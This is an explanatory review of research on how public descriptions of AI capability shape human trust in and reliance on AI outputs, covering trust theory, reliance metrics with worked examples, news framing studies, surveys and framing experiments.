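# How public claims about AI capability affect how much people rely on its outputs

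## What well-calibrated reliance is, and how a description can disturb it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, diagnostic aids and driver-assistance software give answers, recommendations and control actions that a person can accept or reject. *Reliance* means accepting or acting on such an output. Almost everyone comes to a system with some opinion of it, formed from advertisements, news, colleagues' comments and the product's own name, slogan or small print. A *capability narrative* is any public account of what an AI system can or cannot do, whether it comes from a seller, the press or the product's interface. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction, marketing and road safety have studied whether such narratives lead people to accept wrong outputs or reject right ones.

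People relied too much or too little on automation before there were chatbots. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Engineers called the crew's error misuse and the mill operators' error disuse. AI researchers now mostly use the terms overreliance and underreliance, but they still take their definition of trust from Lee and See.

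### Trust, reliance and mental models

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Other researchers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky situation itself. Lee and See distinguished these meanings using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour.

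Many things can keep trust in a system from leading to reliance on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine also tend to keep manual control. An advertisement could therefore raise trust without changing reliance, and a survey of public trust, however large, measures only the attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that the opposite can also happen, when a person distrusts a system but has to rely on it. They also point out that people can give a system a high trust rating just because its advice matches their own opinion.

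Beneath the attitude lies a *mental model*, a person's working picture of what a system is, how it works and where it fails. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe the forming of an accurate mental model as the first stage of trust in automation, because it lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In their account a person holds several candidate pictures of the system at once and gives each a probability. The person also has a standard in mind for the task at hand, which they call a contract. The expected chance that the system will meet the contract is then

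P(success) = Σ P(success | M) × P(M),

where the sum runs over the candidate pictures M. Trust rises with this number, and trust is appropriate when the number equals the system's real chance of success. A capability narrative, in these terms, shifts probability from one picture to another.

In an invented example, a lawyer considers two possibilities about a chatbot. In the first, it is right 95% of the time on everything. In the second, it is right on 95% of summaries but only 40% of requests for legal precedents. An advertisement leads her to give the first possibility a 90% probability, so her expected success rate for precedents is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. If the second possibility is true, she is about 50 percentage points too optimistic about precedents but exactly right about summaries. Seeing a hundred good summaries would not correct her, because they are equally likely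 under both possibilities, so she has to check some precedents.

Lee and See define terms that describe her mistake. *Calibration* is the match between trust and what the system can do. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with capability; when resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Trust has *functional specificity* when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system, and *temporal specificity* when it follows changes from one moment to the next. The lawyer's trust lacks functional specificity, and a slogan about "AI" in general gives her no way to tell which functions to trust.

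Zahedi and colleagues tested their framework on people and found that changing participants' beliefs about an agent also changed their questionnaire ratings of trust. This supports the claim that descriptions affect attitudes, but evidence that attitudes affect behaviour has to come from other experiments.

### Two users who accept 82 answers

Reliance is well calibrated when a person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong outputs, and *underreliance* is rejecting right ones. The natural measures are the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts and the share of right outputs that the person rejects.

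Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ana accepts 76 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 82% of the answers at random, without looking at them.

| | Ana | Ben (on average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers accepted, of 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 65.6 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 6 | 16.4 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 18% |
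| Overreliance | 30% | 82% |

Ana and Ben would look the same in a usage log that counted only acceptances. Ben lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, even though his 82% acceptance rate is close to the AI's 80% accuracy and would pass as "calibrated trust" on a loose reading of the term. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so Ana finishes with 90 correct (76 right answers accepted and 14 wrong ones rejected) and Ben with about 69. Ben would have scored 80 if he had accepted every answer.

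*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to separate these two kinds of failure in real experiments. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's. It then compares three scores: the best an ideal decision-maker could reach with the information available, the best an ideal decision-maker could reach if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, and the real person's own score. The drop from the first score to the second is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The drop from the second to the third is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

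The same accounting works for Ana and Ben if an ideal judge could have spotted every error. If that judge had to accept 82 answers, they would accept all 80 right ones and 2 wrong ones, and score 98. So 2 of Ana's 10 mistakes come from her level of acceptance and 8 from poor discrimination. Ben also loses 2 points to his level of acceptance, and about 29 to poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest gain a human and AI could make together over the better of the two alone. If Ana and Ben would each score below 80 unaided, that gain is 20 points, and Ana's losses are 0.1 and 0.4.

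Guo and colleagues applied this to published data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, and they suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues also found that participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have. But correcting only how often they followed it would have improved their scores very little, because nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. (The estimate of the ideal score was an upper bound, which could exaggerate discrimination loss, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.) A warning that lowered everyone's acceptance by exactly the right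 amount would therefore hardly have helped these people.

Another of their reanalyses covers an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw a heat map of the words that influenced the AI, and others saw a statement of the AI's accuracy. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but the group that saw the accuracy figure had smaller discrimination loss, so a bare claim about capability may sometimes help people choose when to defer. This is weak evidence, because the AI outperformed the participants so consistently that always following it gave a better score than people achieved under nearly every form of assistance, which left them little to gain from choosing when to defer.

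### How studies count the errors

The definitions above are based only on what the AI said and what the person finally did. Some researchers regard the omission of what the person thought beforehand as a serious gap. If a user already believed the wrong answer that the AI then gave, the AI did not change the user's mind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues more generally that how often people end up agreeing with an AI only approximates reliance, because it includes cases where the two happened to think alike.

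The usual repair is to have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer, and then let them revise. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that count when exactly one of the two is right at the start:

- The person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person holds firm (correct self-reliance).
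- The person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches (overreliance).
- The person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches (correct AI reliance).
- The person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person holds firm (incorrect self-reliance).

Raees and Papangelis call this the appropriateness view, and 10 of their 22 studies used it. Another 10 used the "traditional" view and scored the final decision against the AI's answer, as in the table for Ana and Ben. The remaining 2 used a dominance view and judged whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. This view also has a label for cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

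The way reliance is counted can reverse a finding. Suppose Ana answered all 100 questions before she saw the AI's answers. On 5 of the 6 wrong answers she accepted, she had already made the same mistake, so the AI's answer led her to abandon a correct one only once. Suppose also that she first disagreed with the AI on 40 questions, and that the AI was wrong on 15 of them and right on 25. Her behaviour is the same as before, but three ways of counting it give very different rates.

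| What the errors are divided by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong AI answers, all right AI answers | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Disagreements where the AI was wrong, disagreements where it was right | 1 of 15 (7%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| All disagreements | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

Ana's main fault is credulity by the measure in the top row, but stubbornness by those in the other two. Raees and Papangelis give formulas like the bottom row's in their appendix, and complain that the field has not agreed on one. The top row is the right measure of how many wrong answers get past a user, whatever the user believed beforehand, but it overstates how much the AI harmed the user's judgement.

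Comparing real figures requires the same care. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which human teams answered questions with advice from two AIs. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AI led them to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The paper concludes that underreliance exceeded overreliance. That is a fair description of those teams, but comparing the 1.7% with an overreliance rate from the top row would not show that they were unusually wary.

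There are also gaps in what researchers count. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Twenty used lay participants, mostly paid online workers, and 7 simulated the AI. Nearly all used tasks with a fixed correct answer that people could accept or reject. These tables have no cell for someone who keeps two paragraphs of a chatbot's draft and rewrites the third.

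### From a description to a decision

A description affects reliance most directly by setting what a user expects of the first answer. Lee and See note that initial trust comes from experience with similar systems and from reputation and gossip. They distinguish three things a person can know about a system: its *performance* (what it does and how reliably), its *process* (how it works) and its *purpose* (what its designers built it for). Trust between people often starts from performance and ends in something like faith. With machines the order can reverse, because a new user has a statement of the system's purpose but no record of its performance. In a study by Muir and Moray that they cite, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust based on its purpose.

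An older study of alarms, which Lee and See also cite, comes close to testing the effect of a false claim about a machine's accuracy. People respond more slowly to warnings after experiencing false alarms. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller spread gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were, and this counteracted the slowing even though it contradicted what people had seen for themselves.

A description can also affect reliance by calling up an existing stereotype. For example, the *machine heuristic* is the mental shortcut of assuming that whatever a machine produces is accurate and free of bias. *Machine heuristic* (2024) traces the shortcut to a long-standing assumption that machines perform better than people, and offers a seven-item scale for measuring how strongly someone holds it. Across three surveys with 1,129 participants in all, the labels people associated with machines fell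 into six sets, not all of them favorable: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

People's assumptions about machines can also be negative. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) reports that some people judging automated content moderation assume that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, while others assume that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. Trust in other people, fear of AI, experience with technology and political ideology helped predict which assumption a person made. For example, users who distrusted other humans thought better of machines. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann find that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse on tasks that seem subjective, even though this belief is becoming less accurate. So telling people that an AI produced something could make them more likely to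 accept a tax calculation but less likely to accept a condolence letter, and could affect two readers of the same letter differently.

How much an AI label still affects people's judgments is uncertain. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short factual post from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible, more objective and less biased. But across the whole sample, ratings did not differ significantly between the human and AI sources. A difference appeared only among people who held the heuristic strongly, and only in a post hoc analysis. Perhaps the label has less effect now that AI text is so common. The experiment cannot settle this, because it used one short post and measured ratings rather than decisions. Experiments with videos that present AI as a machine, a tool or a companion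 try to change people's underlying picture of AI more forcefully than a label can.

High trust in a system can persist because it leads people to check less. Lee and See report that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can continue to grow even though faults occur. Workload makes this worse. In experiments they review, people whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, but people who also had other duties missed failures of a highly reliable system, and experienced pilots did no better. A person who turns to a chatbot because she is short of time is in the same position as the people with other duties. Checking takes time, though, and Lee and See allow that people who check a reliable system only occasionally may be striking a sensible balance. People who misjudge how reliable a system is will check it too little or too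 much.

High expectations can also produce underreliance. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it once they found that it was not. Trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour more than its average, and people who have stopped using a system can't regain trust in it through experience. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Disclosing a product's weaknesses might therefore reduce its use less than the company fears. The same exaggerated claim can lead to overreliance or underreliance, depending largely on whether the user notices the mistakes.

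### Why an inflated expectation can last

Experience does not always correct this. The simple calculation below shows when it fails to, using hypothetical users and numbers to illustrate the mechanism.

A Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a success rate, can represent a user's belief about an AI's accuracy. Beta(*a*, *b*) is roughly the belief of someone who has seen *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). A user who believes a glowing description starts from Beta(19, 1) and expects 95% accuracy. A neutral user starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and averages 50%. Each new answer adds one to *b* if the user sees that it is wrong and one to *a* if the user thinks it is right, including when the user has missed an error.

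Both users then see 20 answers, 4 of which are wrong, so the true accuracy is 80%. If the impressed user notices only 1 error, her belief becomes Beta(38, 2), whose mean is still 95%. If she notices all 4, it becomes Beta(35, 5), with a mean of 87.5%. For the neutral user, the mean is 20/22, about 91%, after 1 noticed error and 17/22, about 77%, after 4. The last two columns show the results after 200 answers, with the same rates of error and noticing.

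| Starting expectation | 20 answers, 1 of 4 errors noticed | 20 answers, all 4 noticed | 200 answers, 10 of 40 noticed | 200 answers, all 40 noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95%, Beta(19, 1) | 95% | 87.5% | 95% | 81% |
| 50%, Beta(1, 1) | 91% | 77% | 95% | 80% |

After 200 answers, users' estimates of the AI's accuracy depend heavily on how well they check its answers and hardly at all on what they believed at first. Users who catch every error end up near the true figure of 80%. Those who catch only a quarter of the errors settle at 95%, because they notice errors in just 5% of answers, and more experience only makes them surer of that estimate. This happens even to users who start with a neutral view, without any influence from advertising.

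This suggests that the lasting harm of an inflated description, if any, comes more from making users check less carefully than from raising their initial belief. After 20 answers, an impressed user who catches 1 error in 4 would estimate the AI's accuracy at 95%, while a neutral user who catches every error would estimate it at 77%, a gap of about 18 points. If the impressed user also caught every error, the gap would be about 10 points after 20 answers and less than 2 after 200.

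The model leaves out some of what Lee and See report. It gives every noticed error the same weight, so it cannot represent a user who expects perfection and gives up on the AI after one bad mistake. It also treats the rate at which users notice errors as fixed, though growing trust may lower it. Like the lawyer, it treats the AI as equally accurate at everything.

### What "AI is capable" leaves open

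Even a user who knows exactly how good AI is in general cannot tell from that alone whether to accept a particular answer.

In late 2026, AI models are settling famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and has already contributed to solving long-open problems. Telling the public that these systems are toys is bad advice. Yet the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses, was 67% in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* as of September 2026.

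The same firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Among leading models in autumn 2026, the rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Suppose two models know the same amount, and each answers 60 questions in 100 correctly. The model with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, so 29% of the answers that reach the user are wrong. The model with a rate of 4% gives fewer than 2 wrong answers, so about 3% of the answers that reach the user are wrong. A low rate is not a sign of general strength, since the lowest that Artificial Analysis listed in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

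A general claim about AI, positive or negative, can do little more than raise or lower the rate at which a user like Ben accepts its answers. If enthusiastic coverage moves that rate from 82% to 100%, his underreliance falls from 18% to zero and his overreliance rises from 82% to 100%. If a frightening story moves it to 50%, both error rates become 50%. Because he accepts answers at random, the two error rates always add up to 100%, and no message about AI in general will change the sum. The enthusiastic coverage would even raise his score on the yes-or-no questions from 69 to 80. The frightening story would lower it to 50, but people running a campaign would consider the story a success if they measured only overreliance.

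How much a person should rely on an answer also depends on the stakes. If acting on a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, a person should accept the answer only when its chance of being right is above 50/51, or about 98%. An average accuracy of 95% is a good reason to rely on a system for trivia, but not for a drug dose.

Ben needs some sign that differs between right answers and wrong ones. It might be a source he can open, a statement of doubt that goes with real error, or knowledge that the system often gets this type of question wrong. Even a sensible clue can fail on a given answer. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* could compare two AIs, and agreement between them was a reasonable sign that an answer was right. But when the two agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams gave up their own correct answer rose from 1.7% to more than 10%.

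## What is said about AI and what the public believes

A user like Ben, who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, relies on a general impression of AI. Researchers have tried to identify these impressions by coding news articles and asking people. The news is the best-studied source, and the tone of much coverage became more worried after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### The news before and after ChatGPT

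*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyses 5,846 articles from the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. They came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Software labelled each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI with *semantic frames*, standard descriptions of a type of situation and the roles in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, the frame is "Warning", the artists are the speaker and the use of the images is the topic. These labels make it possible to count who warns about what, which a score for positive or negative tone does not.

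Coverage grew from 132 to 842 articles a month. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the "Warning" frame became about three times as common. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after it. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Fraud and abuse with AI tools accounted for much of the increase, but vague references to the risks of AI also roughly doubled.

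Negative coverage can still imply that AI is very capable. One sentence in the collection reports that Google's chief executive had issued a "code red" over the threat ChatGPT posed to the company's search business. The sentence presents ChatGPT as a danger, but it also suggests that ChatGPT is good enough to compete with Google. So a rise in coverage that frames AI as a danger doesn't show that readers came to expect less of AI, and some may have come to expect more.

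The share of AI sentences that treat AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.22% before the launch to 2.33% after. Part of the decline came from a fading cliché in which image software shows what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. But the total number of AI sentences grew so much that the number of these sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, so someone who read the news in general would have met them about five times as often. Phrases such as "AI said" became more common. Readers differ on how human-like all this language is. Ryazanov and colleagues report that their two coders, a computer scientist and a social scientist, agreed on only about 60 to 65% of the sentences.

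Some of the gloom in news coverage of AI has little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, examined 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They also included 4,000 articles that the same search found but that were mainly about other subjects. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each article, reduced it to keywords and classified the article's tone. People who checked the keywords for 100 articles rated 96% of one model's and 82% of the other's as at least moderately relevant.

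The morals of North American articles about AI leaned towards scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while those from the other regions leaned towards development, progress and cooperation. But North American news was more negative in general, and slightly less so about AI than about other subjects. The estimated chance that a North American article was negative was 33% if it was about AI and 41% if it was not. In the other regions, it was 13 to 15% for AI articles and 15 to 25% for other articles. Piper and Pearman also report that North America's excess of cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points once they adjusted for each article's tone. A cautionary moral about AI is one reason to call an article negative, so that adjustment may go too far, and the comparison with other news is better evidence.

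*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US dailies, finds that their AI coverage is mostly cautious and concentrates on everyday uses and current effects. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. A seller's claims can therefore reach readers as news rather than as labelled advertising. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which compares coverage in six countries, reports that left- and right-leaning US outlets emphasise different AI risks.

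### Friends, thieves and autocomplete

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) studied how people see AI by asking them for metaphors. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had people complete the phrase "AI is like". They then used clustering software and their own reading to sort most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The largest were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Only 0.5% of the answers described a thief.

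The researchers scored how human-like each metaphor was by blanking out "AI" and having a language model estimate which pronoun would fill the gap:

score = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ].

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". The researchers measured warmth and competence by how close each metaphor was to lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

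Over the period, scores for human-likeness rose by 34% and for warmth by 41%, while scores for competence fell by 8%. People more often described AI as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often as a computer or search engine. The public seems to find AI friendlier, but the evidence that it finds AI slightly less able is weak. The scoring method rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm, so it can badly misread individual answers. The fall in competence may also reflect the switch from computers to friends, because the word lists associate machines with competence, and people who start calling a chatbot a friend don't necessarily think it is right less often.

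The metaphors people use for AI are associated with how much they trust it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in people's trust ratings, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. The metaphors may influence trust or simply reflect it. Researchers can test whether they influence it by describing the same chatbot to different people with different metaphors.

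*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines text analysis of millions of newspaper articles and tweets with 57 interviews of people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It identifies three continuing debates among professionals: whether AI's abilities come from top-down design or emerge from training at scale, whether AI is a passive tool or a human-like mind, and whether to slow its development. The first two are partly about capability, and a person's side in them could affect which tasks they would hand over to AI.

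*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) covers claims that either dismiss or inflate these models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Lin argues that slogans on both sides describe something real as if it were the whole picture. Some of them began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, was shorthand for a broad critique of large models that also covered the sources of their training data and the harm that synthetic text could do.

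| Misconception | What is true | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It's just autocomplete | Models first learn by predicting the next piece of text | Products add further training and often tools such as search |
| It's the average of the internet | Training gives a model a range of likely continuations | Prompts and settings determine which one appears, so blandness is a product choice |
| It only memorises | Models sometimes reproduce text word for word | They also recombine what they have learned |
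| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself doesn't change during a chat | The product may store information separately |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | The training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is a separate matter from having beliefs or aims |

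Dismissive accounts of AI also appear in official documents. Lin cites policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science that describe AI as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats thinking as all or nothing, when an editor needs to know how reliable a given system is at a given task. An author who believed the policy might underrely on AI by rejecting a sound criticism of her statistics because it came from a chatbot. Lin's article is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how many people hold each misconception or how it affects their decisions.

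### What people say in surveys

Surveys come closer to measuring whether people expect AI's answers to be right. In December 2025, Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults, matched to the population by age, gender and region, for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Participants rated how far they trusted the accuracy of information from "AI chatbots" (the questionnaire's term) and five other sources, on a four-point scale from "Not at all" to "Very much". Each person answered for two of six topics, so each topic had about 670 respondents.

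| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

The "at least somewhat" column has had the most attention, but it combines people who firmly trust chatbots with people who trust them only somewhat. Respondents generally trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media. Trust varied by less than 8 points across the first five topics. If chatbots are much better at some of these topics than others, people's trust lacks the functional specificity that Lee and See describe, but the survey has no accuracy figures to test this.

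These percentages are probably too high for Britain as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, and 93% of their sample had used a chatbot. About 68% used one at least weekly, compared with 35% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people, depending on the topic. If we assume an odds ratio of 4 and reduce the share of weekly users to 35%, a rough correction lowers the health figure from 67% to about 57%, which is still a majority.

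Surveys of Americans show more pessimism, largely because they cover a different question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, on the impact they expected AI to have over the next 20 years. Of those surveyed, 40% expected a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative impact on themselves and 23% a positive one. Someone who expects a negative impact can still think a chatbot is excellent at tax questions, and may even be worried because it is so good.

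Adults under 30 are the most likely age group to use chatbots (66%) but also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society. About half of all adults never use a chatbot. Six in ten of them gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. These worries could reflect underreliance or sound judgment about the tasks non-users have in mind. Non-users may still use some AI, since 60% of all adults read the AI summaries above search results.

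Survey questions about "AI" in general hide large differences in attitudes between uses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, finds more support where AI seems to assist human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and more scepticism where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights, as in surveillance. A national figure for trust in AI therefore depends heavily on which uses respondents have in mind. When Pew asked people what technology they first think of when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

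Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. They attribute this to a sense of magic that fades when people understand how the technology works. The Pew figures seem to point the other way, since 20% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for society, against 13% of those who had heard a little. But hearing a lot about AI is different from understanding it, and those who had heard a lot were almost as negative (39% against 41%). The main difference was that fewer of them were unsure. If Tully and colleagues are right, literacy training could reduce people's use of AI without making them any better at spotting its errors.

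### What moves trust

Social media posts provide a record over time, which one-off surveys do not. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analyses 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, dated from the launch of ChatGPT to June 2025. Five paid annotators labelled each post in a sample, and the researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three agreed. A language model, GPT-5.1, then labelled the whole collection and classified 31% of posts as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither.

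Trust rose in mid-2023, after the releases of GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and distrust spiked around OpenAI's developer conference late that year. Trust had a small lead overall, but that lead is not robust. In the sample that people labelled, distrust was ahead by 979 posts to 812, and the classifier identified only 15% of the posts that expressed both. Many posts are about how well a product was working that week, such as one labelled as distrust that begins, "GPT4 is working really badly all of a sudden."

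The shifts in trust around releases could come from headlines and advertising or from changes in the product, which people try within hours. Posters cited their own experience as the reason for their trust or distrust far more often than media or expert reports. This is evidence against the idea that people simply get their trust from the news. But the forums attract people who use these products, and people can be wrong about what influenced them. A user may credit her own experience when an advertisement had led her to check fewer of the answers.

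Surveys have the same problem. In Enock and Margetts's survey, regular use was the strongest predictor of trust, but using chatbots may build trust, and people who already trust them may use them more. The survey didn't measure exposure to news or advertising. Pew's question about how much people have heard or read about AI doesn't distinguish critical reporting from promotion.

A correlation between reading the news and trusting AI could be misleading. Suppose 80% of chatbot users trust AI and 40% of non-users do, and that reading the news has no effect on trust in either group. If 70% of keen news readers are users, but only 30% of other people are, then 68% of the keen readers will trust AI, against 52% of the others, a 16-point gap that the news did not cause. Comparing users only with other users would remove the gap. But if the news had persuaded some of those readers to try a chatbot,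 the same comparison would hide a real effect.

National trends are also hard to interpret. According to ContentGrip's *Public trust in AI rises as media sentiment turns more sceptical*, CARMA reported that public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, while signals of trust in media coverage fell from 35% to 26%. CARMA sells media analysis, so it has an interest in the subject.

Random assignment solves the problem, because it gives some people a claim and withholds it from others who are otherwise alike. Few researchers in this field have used it. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% were ordinary surveys and 12.4% were survey experiments. Even an experiment shows little about reliance if its final measure is a trust rating. Enock and Margetts similarly point out that people may consult a chatbot because it is available at once, even if they trust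 a doctor more.

### Too much faith or too little

Enthusiasts and critics both understate how hard it is to tell whether the public over- or underestimates AI. A survey answer of "somewhat" on a four-point scale can't be checked against AI's actual accuracy. Even a precise estimate could be checked only if it was for a specific task and model.

Of the two equally knowledgeable models compared earlier, the one that often guesses gets about 71% of the answers it gives right, and the one that usually declines to answer when it doesn't know gets about 97% right. Someone who expects 90% of a chatbot's factual answers to be right would overestimate the first model's accuracy by about 19 points and underestimate the second's by about 7.

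Whether a belief about AI is accurate depends just as much on the task. Someone who thinks of AI as autocomplete would not predict GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues who wrote that "AI is like a God because It knows everything" would not predict that even the top scorer on AA-Omniscience failed to answer about a third of its factual questions correctly. Each could be badly wrong about one test but roughly right about the other.

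People's impressions also go out of date. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after a few invented references may have judged that product correctly and still underestimate a current one that searches the web. Lin recommends that any description of a model's abilities specify the product around it, including its tools and settings. The UK respondents rated "AI chatbots" as a group, so their answers may combine experience of a free 2023 chatbot with experience of a much stronger one from the month of the survey.

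## Experiments that change what users are told before they use an AI

Since 2020, several teams have described AI differently to randomly chosen groups of people, using metaphors, news articles, videos and short statements about a chatbot's motives. The descriptions changed people's beliefs about an AI more reliably than they changed which of its answers people accepted.

### Three videos about language models

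For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos about large language models, each under five minutes long. The videos shared a narrator, an animation style and a passage on how models learn from text. They differed mainly in one section, which followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings, by its purpose or by its intentions.

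In the machine video, the narrator explained that a model repeatedly predicts the next word, and discussed ways to finish the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." In the tool video, he listed uses such as summarising text and gave tips for writing requests. In the companion video, he compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who truly cares about you, and the model appeared as a robot figure instead of a labelled box.

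In November 2024, 470 American adults who reported little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 in the group that watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so its viewers had drawn some conclusions beyond what it said. Ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 5.00 in the companion group and 4.47 in the others, while ratings of emotional capacities averaged 2.15 and 1.62. Every group rated physiological capacities near the bottom of the scale.

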